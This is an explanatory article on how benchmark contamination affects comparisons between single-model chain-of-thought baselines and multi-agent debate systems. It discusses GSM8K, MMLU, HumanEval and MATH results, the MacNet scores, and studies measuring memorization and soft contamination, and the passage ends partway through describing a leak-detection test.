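# Benchmark contamination and the strength of single-agent chain-of-thought baselines

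## What is being compared when one model is tested against a team of models?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one short fragment at a time. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Since about 2023, many researchers have had several models work on the same question, so that each can use what the others wrote before the group settles on an answer. A paper that proposes such a team usually compares its accuracy with that of a baseline, the simpler method that the team has to beat. The baseline is usually one model that reasons step by step on its own.

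The single-model baseline often scores as well as the team, or better, on old, widely published benchmarks. Teamwork may add little to a capable model. Another possible explanation is contamination, the presence of test material in training data. The questions on these benchmarks have been on the internet for years, often with their answers, so a model that saw them in training may owe part of its score to recall. Evaluating this explanation requires knowing what each system does with a question.

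### One problem, four procedures

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 25 miles.

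The simplest procedure is to ask the model for only the answer. This takes one call (one request and one reply). Models often get problems with several steps wrong this way. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model's direct answer was 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with its working written out, the model wrote out its own working (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and got the answer right.

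Those written intermediate steps before the answer are called a chain of thought, or CoT. A single CoT still takes only one call, but the reply is longer. The order matters. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. A CoT can also lead to a wrong answer. On the problem about Henry's trip, Google's PaLM 540B model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, without accounting for the 15 miles left after the second stop.

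PaLM produced that answer by greedy decoding, taking the most probable next fragment at every point. Wang and colleagues proposed a method called self-consistency, which instead draws the fragments at random, weighted by their probability, so that repeated runs give different chains, and then takes the most common final answer. Both of the sampled chains they print for Henry's trip reach 25, by slightly different steps. With five samples, which require five calls to the model, the answers might be 25, 40, 25, 25 and 35, and the vote would go to 25. The experiments mostly used 40 samples, which raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, though Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 to limit computation.

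The chains described so far do not influence one another, but in debate they do. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which several instances of a model, the agents, first answer separately. Each agent then receives the other agents' solutions in its prompt, with a request for an updated answer. Suppose three agents open with 40, 25 and 25 on Henry's problem. In the second round, the agent that answered 40 sees two solutions that put the second stop at mile 45, and it will probably switch. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins, according to the conference version of the paper (Du and colleagues, 2024).

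The exchange can correct an agent's answer or make it worse. One of the paper's examples concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 gems, and the other gave the correct total of 595. After reading the other solution, the first agent adopted the right number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 only in the third round. In another example, an agent began with the correct answer, 40 people at a concert, but changed it to 38.4 after reading a wrong solution.

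In Du and colleagues' published code, the opening answers count as round one, so a debate with three agents and two rounds takes six calls, three for opening answers and three for revisions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts the opening answers separately, so it lists nine responses for three agents and two rounds. Either way, the debate gets several times as many calls as a single chain-of-thought answer, which could help it regardless of any discussion. For this reason, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine samples.

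### What makes it a team

A single-agent system is one model working in one continuous line of reasoning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) still counts a system as single-agent if the model uses tools such as a search engine or reviews its own work. A multi-agent system has several model instances, at least one of which reads another's output before the final answer. Debate is one kind. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes others, in which one agent writes a plan and another carries it out, or two agents argue opposite sides before a judge.

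By this definition self-consistency is not a multi-agent system, since no chain reads another. But Du and colleagues list a vote over separate answers as "Multi-Agent (Majority)", and Kim and colleagues include among their multi-agent designs one whose agents never communicate. This labeling affects the multi-agent gain, which is the team's accuracy minus the baseline's on the same questions. On 100 GSM8K problems with GPT-3.5, Du and colleagues report 77% for a single answer, 81% for the vote and 85% for debate. Debate's gain is therefore eight points over a single answer and four over the vote. Each accuracy has a standard error of roughly four points, so a test of this size can't distinguish the smaller gain from chance.

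The agents in a team are commonly copies of one model. Du and colleagues describe theirs this way, and Li and colleagues define an agent as a base model, which may be the same for every agent, plus a prompt that gives it a role. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. They differ only in their instructions, in the random draws behind each reply and in the text they receive from one another. In Du and colleagues' experiments, telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the debate's accuracy on one benchmark from 71.1% to 74.2%, but it added nothing to what the model had learned in training. If GPT-3.5 had memorised the answer to Henry's problem, that answer would be available both to the single model and to every agent in the debate.

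In one exception, Du and colleagues also had ChatGPT debate with Bard, Google's chatbot, on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the pair solved 17. Models from two companies may have been trained on different test questions, so together they can have memorised more than either has alone, which can't happen with copies of one model.

### The benchmarks and why they are so well known

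Most tests of multi-agent systems have used self-contained questions, according to Kim and colleagues, rather than tasks in which a model has to act and respond to what happens. Five benchmarks of this kind come up again and again:

- GSM8K (2021) has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write both the problems and the solutions, and set aside about 1,000 problems for testing.
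- MATH (2021) has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, all with full solutions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) presented in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*.
- MMLU (2020) has thousands of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
- HumanEval (2021) has short programming problems, and scores the model's code by running it against a set of tests.
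- GPQA (2023) has multiple-choice science questions by experts in the field; papers often use its Diamond subset of 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups of solutions. Research papers also reproduce benchmark problems. Wang and colleagues' paper includes Henry's problem with two correct solutions, and Du and colleagues' appendix goes through a series of GSM8K problems. Many of the problems in MATH were already on a website for competition mathematics before the benchmark was created. After several years of such copying, a developer who collects text from the web will find it difficult to leave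 out every copy of a heavily studied benchmark.

Derived datasets are a less obvious route to contamination. *TinyGSM* (2023) consists of synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, which GPT-3.5 generated along with solutions in Python. Training on them raised a small model, Phi-1.5, from 44.6% to 68.2% on the GSM8K test. We can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement was specific to GSM8K rather than a general gain in arithmetic.

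Scores on these benchmarks have risen sharply. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that a model trained with their method on GSM8K's practice problems would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (weights) to solve 80% of the test. Their largest model had 175 billion, tens of thousands of times fewer. Two years later Huang and colleagues measured 95.5% for GPT-4 on a sample of 200 problems, with one reply per problem. Models had improved over those two years, but GSM8K had also been public throughout, and the score alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

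### Three kinds of prior knowledge

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's test items, their answers or close variants of them. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) counts rephrased items as well as exact copies, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that also includes translations. Training on the roughly 7,500 GSM8K problems provided for that purpose is legitimate and doesn't count as contamination.

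Contamination is a property of the data, and two more terms describe its consequences. Exposure is whether, and how often, a model saw a given item in training. Inflation is the part of a model's score that would vanish without exposure to the test material. Exposure can occur without inflation, because a model may have seen Henry's problem once and retained nothing of it, or may be able to solve it anyway.

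Suppose a model gives the right answer, 25. It may have been exposed to the item and be repeating a memorised answer. In that case, its success is not evidence that it can solve such problems.

A model may instead have general knowledge of the subject, such as how to subtract or how to work out where on the route "15 miles before the end" is. Nobody objects to that, since the test is meant to measure it. Acceptable knowledge is harder to separate from contamination when a benchmark asks for facts. One MMLU question asks how a doctor would detect an enlarged salivary gland under the jaw, and a model may well have learned the answer from an anatomy textbook. Whether that is a problem depends on the claim one wants to make. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that prior access to information counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach the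 score by some route other than the ability in question. Having read a textbook is a legitimate route if MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge of medicine, but not if it is supposed to measure reasoning.

Finally, the model may be familiar with the format and the standard solution methods. GSM8K problems are short stories with a few numbers in them, and each answer is a single number. A model trained on thousands of them may have learned a routine that usually works without much understanding of the story, even if it has never seen Henry's problem.

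Changing the problem helps to tell these apart. If the trip is 70 miles long and everything else stays the same, the second stop is at mile 55 and the answer is 35. A model that relies on the memorised answer will still give 25, while one with a good routine will give 35. The second model may still go wrong if the story also mentions that Henry paid 12 dollars for lunch and its routine uses every number. Angulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that scored highly on newly written word problems often failed after such changes.

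Angulo and colleagues also count an over-learned format as contamination, which they call "distributional". This is defensible, because an over-learned format can also make a score overstate a model's ability. But the narrower definition separates two problems that need different remedies. Writing new questions prevents a model from relying on memorised items, but not from using a learned routine that works equally well on the new questions.

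Exposure to the test items is a reason to distrust a strong baseline, and familiarity with the format may be one too, but general knowledge of the subject is not. Contamination alone doesn't explain why a single chain of thought looks so strong beside a team, because the team usually runs on the same model. Prior knowledge of the items or format distorts the comparison only if it raises the single model's score by more than it raises the team's.

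## Who said that embedded benchmark knowledge makes single agents look strong, and did their data show it?

In *Scaling Large-Language-Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced MacNet, a multi-agent system, and compared it with a single chain of thought and several other methods. The single chain beat some of the teams of agents. Qian and colleagues suggested that the model already had knowledge of well-studied benchmarks, but they did not test for contamination. Their scores fit this explanation on one famous benchmark and contradict it on another.

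### How MacNet works

MacNet is a network of nodes joined by one-way links, with no loops. Each node has an actor, an agent that writes or revises a solution, and each link has a critic, an agent that comments on it. The first version of the paper called actors "assistants" and critics "instructors". In the simplest arrangement, a chain, the first actor writes a solution, the critic on the next link suggests improvements, and the second actor revises the solution. This repeats until the end of the chain. Each actor passes on only its solution, not the conversation behind it, which keeps the prompts short. Where several links lead to the same node, its actor combines the incoming solutions.

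The number of agents is the number of nodes plus the number of links. The main comparison used about four nodes. A chain of four nodes has three links and seven agents. A mesh links every pair of nodes, so a four-node mesh has six links and ten agents. A mesh of 50 nodes, the largest size in the paper, has 1,275 agents.

The agents and the single-agent baseline all ran on GPT-3.5. The agents differed in their profiles, which came from a pool of 4,000 that GPT-4 had written, and in their temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. The temperature fell from 1 at the start of the network to 0 at the end. Removing both the profiles and the randomness lowered performance by an average of 2.69%.

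### The scores

Qian and colleagues used four benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, SRDD and CommonGen-Hard. SRDD tasks require writing a whole piece of software from a written description, and CommonGen-Hard tasks require writing coherent sentences that use a given set of concepts. Both have composite scores, which combine qualities such as completeness and whether the program runs for SRDD, and grammar and relevance for CommonGen-Hard.

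Besides CoT, the comparison included AutoGPT, which is a single agent that plans and uses tools, and two earlier multi-agent systems, GPTSwarm and AgentVerse. The last six rows show different arrangements of MacNet.

| Method | MMLU | HumanEval | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 0.354 | 0.610 | 0.722 | 0.617 |
| AutoGPT | 0.449 | 0.481 | 0.735 | 0.597 |
| GPTSwarm | 0.237 | 0.497 | 0.710 | 0.622 |
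| AgentVerse | 0.298 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.540 |
| MacNet, chain | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.806 | 0.590 |
| MacNet, star | 0.446 | 0.555 | 0.768 | 0.738 |
| MacNet, tree | 0.342 | 0.488 | 0.804 | 0.772 |
| MacNet, mesh | 0.683 | 0.512 | 0.779 | 0.553 |
| MacNet, layered | 0.278 | 0.494 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| MacNet, random | 0.688 | 0.524 | 0.805 | 0.591 |

Qian and colleagues wrote that CoT did well on "certain datasets", which they did not name, and even surpassed some multi-agent methods. They said this was primarily because "the underlying knowledge of widely-researched benchmarks is largely embedded in foundational models" (general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5), which makes these tasks "simple" for a single agent. The 2025 conference version replaces "primarily" with "largely".

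The HumanEval results fit this explanation, since CoT beat the chain by 24 points and every other MacNet arrangement by at least five. But on MMLU, which is at least as widely studied, the chain beat CoT by 31 points. If the single agent's strength came from knowledge of famous benchmarks, CoT should have done well on both.

The results on the less famous benchmarks are inconclusive. The chain beat CoT by eight points on SRDD and trailed it by about three on CommonGen-Hard, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average gain over CoT was larger on these two benchmarks than on the two famous ones for the star, tree and layered arrangements, as the explanation would require, but smaller for the chain, mesh and random ones. This comparison is crude because a point of SRDD quality is not equivalent to a point of MMLU accuracy.

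CoT also beat at least one of the two earlier multi-agent systems on all four benchmarks, including SRDD, which the same research group had recently published, so a benchmark's fame cannot explain all of these results. AgentVerse, using the same model, beat CoT on HumanEval by almost 12 points, so any knowledge of HumanEval in GPT-3.5 did not prevent a multi-agent system from improving on the single agent.

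### GPT-3.5's scores elsewhere

The MMLU result looks stranger beside other reported GPT-3.5 scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 70.0% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, with five example questions in the prompt, and 48.1% on HumanEval, with no examples. DeepBenchmark's unofficial listing, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, gives almost the same MMLU score, 69.8%, but 68% on HumanEval. The HumanEval scores may differ because they come from different versions of GPT-3.5. Qian and colleagues used a Turbo version.

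Their CoT baseline therefore scored about half of what GPT-3.5 normally gets on MMLU. The best MacNet arrangement, at 68.8%, fell just short of the normal score. Most of the chain's large gain on MMLU may thus come from an unusually weak baseline. On HumanEval, the baseline's 61.0% lies between the two published figures, but the chain's 37.2% is below both, so there the team did unusually badly. Neither result is good evidence of what a well-run team adds to a well-run single agent.

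A defender of the explanation could reply that a benchmark's fame is a poor measure of how much of it a model saw in training, and that GPT-3.5 may have seen HumanEval but not MMLU. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI found that 25% of HumanEval, but only about 0.6% of MMLU, overlapped with the training data of GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. However, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, which used a different method, classed 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated. It estimated that contamination raised accuracy by three to about five points, depending on the subject.

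These effects are small compared with the differences in the MacNet table. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on all of HumanEval and 65.58% on the problems without detected overlap, only 1.4 points lower. OpenAI's method looked for matching strings of text, so it could miss reworded copies, and GPT-3.5 may have depended more on memory than GPT-4 did. But exposure would have to raise the single agent's score by 24 points more than the team's to explain the chain's result on HumanEval, even though every agent in the team was the same model.

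### Other explanations for the same scores

The chain may have scored poorly on HumanEval because its agents broke correct programs. One careless change can make a working program fail its tests. In the conference version of the paper, actors adopted 93.10% of the critics' suggestions, which leaves little protection against a bad one. Suppose the first actor in a four-node chain was as accurate as CoT, at 61%, and later actors never repaired a wrong program. If each of the three revisions then broke 15% of the programs that were still correct, final accuracy would be about 37%, which is what the chain scored.

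That calculation shows only that a modest rate of damage would be enough. The other arrangements complicate it, because a mesh has more critics than a chain but scored 14 points higher on HumanEval. Perhaps an actor that receives several solutions can recover one that another branch has spoiled. Criticism also does not always make code worse. *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation* (2025) describes a loop of one actor and one critic, both running on DeepSeek-V3. With equal computation, the loop outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, on scientific programming. More complex teams did not perform significantly better than the loop.

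The low MMLU scores may have more to do with answer formatting. Most programs that grade multiple-choice tests look for a letter in a particular place and mark the answer wrong if they can't find one. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would get 25%. GPTSwarm scored 23.7% and MacNet's layered arrangement 27.8%, but GPT-3.5 got 70% in OpenAI's test, so it is hard to believe that it was close to guessing in these two systems. If CoT also reached the right answer 70% of the time, but the grader could read only half of its replies, it would score 35%, almost exactly the figure in the table. In that case a chain might gain only because later actors fixed the answer's format. This is a conjecture, which the agents' original replies could confirm or rule out.

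The CoT baseline may also have had a weak prompt. OpenAI's five example questions would have shown GPT-3.5 both the task and the expected form of answer. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding a worked example to the prompt, using ChatGPT-3.5 on 100 GSM8K problems. Without the example, a single agent solved 69% and a debate among three agents solved 78%. With it, the single agent solved 83% and the debate 81%. The debate went from nine points ahead to two points behind, although the model and its exposure to GSM8K were the same. The exact figures are uncertain with only 100 problems, but the averages over three benchmarks shifted the same way, from a multi-agent gain of about four points to a loss of about two.

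Their study also gives some support to the idea that teams spoil correct answers. The most common error in the discussions was an agent dropping its correct initial answer after reading the others' responses. Qian and colleagues cite this paper, which appeared four months before theirs, but in their remark about CoT they mention only the knowledge embedded in the model.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) came closer to testing that idea. It compared single agents with five kinds of team, using three families of models and two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Both sides had the same budget of thinking tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces while it reasons. The single agents did as well as the teams or better, except when the experimenters sufficiently degraded the single agents' ability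 to use the material in the prompt. The paper attributes many of the gains reported for teams to computation and context. It also checks for memorisation by paraphrasing the questions. This helps show whether a model depends on the exact wording, but a model that has learned the answer may still recall it, because paraphrasing leaves the answer unchanged.

### A claim that can be tested

Qian and colleagues' sentence is hard to test because "underlying knowledge" could mean either a general command of Python or exposure to the HumanEval problems themselves, and only exposure would be contamination. They then argue that real-world systems can't rely on a foundation model already having all the knowledge a new task requires, and that MacNet is more promising for that reason. This suggests that teams should have a larger advantage on material the model has not seen.

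In the terms of the previous section, the multi-agent gain should be larger on unexposed items than on exposed ones. Let S be the accuracy of the single agent and T that of the team, and let the subscripts e and u stand for exposed and unexposed items. The claim is then

T<sub>u</sub> − S<sub>u</sub> > T<sub>e</sub> − S<sub>e</sub>

which is the same as

S<sub>e</sub> − S<sub>u</sub> > T<sub>e</sub> − T<sub>u</sub>.

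Contamination explains the strong baseline only if the single agent loses more accuracy than the team when both move from familiar questions to new ones. Suppose the single agent scores 80% on familiar questions and the team scores 82%. If they score 60% and 70% on new questions, the gain from teamwork has risen from two points to ten, and contamination was hiding most of it. If they score 65% and 67% instead, both familiar-question scores were inflated by 15 points, but the gain is still two points, so contamination does not explain the strong baseline.

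The test needs equally difficult questions that the model has and hasn't seen, because a team of agents may help more with hard questions whether or not the model has seen them. The model, prompts and amount of computation must also be the same for both sets. For MacNet, the test would run CoT and the chain on HumanEval and on newly written Python problems that are just as hard. If the chain still trailed CoT by 24 points on the new problems, GPT-3.5's exposure to HumanEval would not explain the gap.

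## How does benchmark material in training raise the score of a single chain of thought?

A language model learns from benchmark material as it does from any other text. Training adjusts its weights to make each next fragment of a passage more probable. After training on the problem about Henry's bike trip and its solution, the model is slightly more likely to write that solution when it is given the problem again. It may have learned the answer (25 miles), all the steps leading to it, or only the habit of solving such problems in the expected form.

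Benchmark material can enter at each stage of training. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of prompts with example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists files from a benchmark's repository among the routes into pretraining, and question sets that resemble the benchmark among the routes into fine-tuning. It also lists developers deliberately adding test items to climb a leaderboard.

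### Copies of the test in web text

A verbatim copy of a benchmark problem helps the model most. For MATH or GSM8K, it usually includes a worked solution, which the model can later reproduce as its chain of thought. Measuring the effect requires knowing how many copies were in the training data, and outsiders seldom know that about a commercial model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, therefore trained their own models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions into ordinary web text, keeping the total amount of text the same for each model size. Each model then wrote a solution to every test problem.

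With up to about 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of the uncontaminated models, which solved almost no problems. At around 100 copies, it jumped to its maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

Exposure to the test showed up much sooner in the models' loss. Loss measures how improbable a model finds the correct solution text, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of their uncontaminated models and extrapolated it to unlimited computation, which gave a floor of 3.594. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test were below that floor. A single copy therefore made the models assign higher probability to the correct solutions without helping them answer more questions.

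The researchers also tested the models on two altered versions of the problems. One changed the wording but kept the numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answers. Accuracy on both versions fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, at most 0.04%. The models had memorized solutions without learning any usable mathematics from them.

Recitation gets harder as the solution gets longer, because one wrong fragment can throw it off course. For most of the models, the loss on the fragment at position t of a solution roughly followed

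L<sub>t</sub> ≈ E + A t<sup>−α</sup>

Here E is a constant error on every fragment. The second term shrinks as the recitation goes on, since the text already written narrows down what comes next. Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of reproducing a solution of T fragments:

P(T) ≈ exp[ −E(T − 1) − A(T<sup>1−α</sup> − 1)/(1 − α) ]

If E were 0.01 and nothing else mattered, the model would reproduce a 100-fragment solution about 37% of the time and a 400-fragment one about 2% of the time. With many copies in the training data, E falls almost to zero. If α is also above 1, the probability of reproducing a solution levels off above zero as the solution gets longer, so the model can recite even very long solutions.

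Random sampling has a similar effect. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models that had seen 10 copies or fewer. At high contamination, it cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40, back to the uncontaminated level, although temperatures up to 0.56 did little harm. The drop was larger for longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 fragments and by about 100% on solutions of 400. An evaluator who samples answers at random, as most voting and debate methods do, may therefore see less of this memorization than one who always takes the most probable fragment.

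### Paraphrases and translations

Developers commonly try to remove test items by searching the training data for matching strings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this misses a lot of material that still points to the right answer, including paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data. The model can also combine such pieces. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a model assembles a memorised text from several passages that only partly overlap.

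A paraphrase or translation of a test can convey the answers and the logic of the solutions without the exact wording. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues (2024), who trained models further on translations of English benchmarks and found that scores rose on the English originals. A search for matching English text would not have found those translations.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common reworded benchmark material is in the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched all of the model's fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, for what they call semantic duplicates. A training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the two look different. They used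 software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test item, then had a language model judge samples of the matches.

Every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. The researchers then ran these duplicates through the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed about 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP ones.

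Some of this is hard to call contamination. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is another function that does the same. This is a standard exercise, and a model that got better at Python in general by training on it would have gained legitimate knowledge.

### Practice problems and synthetic lookalikes

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether the improvement was that general. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half and tested it on both. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (deductions from a story). The example answers were chains of thought written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

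On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half seen in training and the unseen half, and exact copies and reworded items produced similar gains. Exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles added 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the seen half and 9 on the unseen half, while reworded items helped the unseen half more, adding 7 points compared with 2 on the seen half.

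A model that improves on problems it never saw can't have memorised their answers, so it must have learned something about how to solve that type of problem. But scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement "shallow generalization". They acknowledge that these related benchmarks are not very good checks. Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on the one paired with MuSR, and the one paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions. A better teacher model produced larger gains, so part of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

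This complicates any comparison between seen and unseen questions. If half of a benchmark is in the training data, scores on the other half may also be too high, and treating that half as clean would understate the inflation.

The practice problems that come with many benchmarks can also teach a model routines that help it on the test. Training on these problems is legitimate, but *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on another random part of the same benchmark as contamination, which it calls "domain-level". Synthetic problems that resemble the benchmark's, such as those in TinyGSM, can teach the same routines.

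Fine-tuning on practice problems can also lower a score. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on the MATH practice set, the loss on the test solutions fell in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and rose in models that had seen more. On problems with new numbers, the same fine-tuning usually lowered the loss, even in contaminated models. It seems to have taught the models a little mathematics while overwriting the solutions they had memorised, and at this size the forgetting had the larger effect in the more contaminated models. A drop in a test score after such training can be a sign that contamination had inflated the score.

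### Worked solutions and the habit of writing out steps

Worked solutions also teach a model to write out its reasoning without being asked. *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, April 2023) reported an early sign of this. Telling the older model GPT-3 to think step by step had raised its score on MultiArith, a published set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. ChatGPT usually did best on arithmetic problems without that instruction, and could write out the steps anyway. The instruction still helped it on other kinds of reasoning.

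One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on these problems, or on very similar ones, together with step-by-step solutions. But ChatGPT also wrote out steps unprompted for some plain arithmetic. In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023), it received arithmetic expressions with only the instruction "Calculate:". It wrote out steps for the long ones and answered the easy ones directly. It got 74% right with this prompt, and 66% when the prompt asked for step-by-step work.

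*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) gives a more general reason. Developers now build chain of thought heavily into the later stages of training, so ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 use it by default on reasoning problems. An unrequested chain of thought is therefore good evidence that a model was trained on chains of thought, but only weak evidence that it was trained on a particular test. A plain prompt to a recent model is also already a strong baseline, whether or not the benchmark leaked.

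Leaked worked solutions provide this training in form and also give the model information about the test itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the result on six benchmarks in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. Five consist mainly of competition or quantitative problems: OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, AMC 2023, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition. The sixth is GPQA Diamond. Most of the benchmarks come with answers but no full solutions, so the researchers had another model, QwQ-32B, write the chains of thought. It had up to 64 attempts at each problem, and if none succeeded, the researchers used an incorrect solution.

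They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on different sets of data. One set had 15,000 clean examples. Another had 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks (about 13,700 examples in total). A third had 1.2 million clean examples.

| Benchmark | 15,000 clean | 13,700 with the benchmarks | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 50.81% | 58.52% | 63.70% |
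| AIME 2025 | 21.67% | 40.00% | 60.00% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.17% | 40.00% | 62.50% |
| Minerva Math | 34.01% | 44.49% | 37.50% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.50% | 77.50% | 92.50% |
| Average, including GPQA Diamond | 42.47% | 53.27% | 61.18% |

The leaked benchmarks raised the average score by 10.80 points over the 15,000 clean examples. The AMC 2023 score didn't change, while the AIME 2025 score rose by 18 points, which is only five or six more correct answers because the test has 30 problems. On Minerva Math, the contaminated model even beat the one trained on 1.2 million clean examples, although many of the leaked solutions were wrong because QwQ-32B had solved only 57% of that benchmark.

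It is unclear how much of the 10.80-point gain comes from memorization. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues leaked only half of each benchmark, and the model's average score was still 8.82 points higher than that of a model trained on the same 10,000 clean examples. If only the leaked problems had benefited, we would expect roughly half the gain from leaking everything. The two comparisons use different clean baselines, so this is only weak evidence that scores on the unseen half improved too.

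Another hint comes from models that could already reason at length. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several of them on only half of each benchmark. The average score of one based on Llama 8B rose from 48.38% to 60.14%, while one based on Qwen 7B gained less than three points. The training raised the models' confidence in their answers by a similar amount on seen and unseen problems. The researchers conclude that such models learn the knowledge and reasoning behind the solutions instead of memorising particular texts, which also explains why methods of detecting contamination mostly failed on them. Greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, but the conclusion agrees with what Spiesberger and colleagues found on unseen items.

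### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning works differently, because it doesn't show the model a solution. Wang and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. An attempt gets a reward r<sub>i</sub> of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training then makes the attempt more or less probable according to

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

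If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Training on a leaked question this way can therefore raise the model's success rate on it only if the model already answers it correctly some of the time.

This may be why leaked questions had little effect at this stage. After clean fine-tuning, the Qwen model averaged 39.72% when reinforcement learning included benchmark questions and 40.53% when it didn't. For a Llama model the figures were 37.59% and 35.37%. Wang and colleagues report no significant difference after their short runs. They also point out that reasoning models usually need many more training steps, often thousands, before they improve much, so longer exposure might well have an effect.

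Reinforcement learning on clean data didn't remove existing score inflation. Afterwards, the Qwen model fine-tuned on leaked solutions averaged 45.55%, five points above the model trained on clean data at both stages.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, even though the Olmo team reports scores on that benchmark. The team has since corrected the error.

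### An answer that survives rewording

In the experiments on MATH, the benefit of contamination disappeared once the wording changed. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, obtained the opposite result with a test that general ability alone can't solve. One of its tasks is to write a Python function that keeps the records whose value is at least some number. The task shows four possible numbers (3, 5, 7 and 9) and a meaningless code, or key. A private list assigns one of the numbers to that key, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

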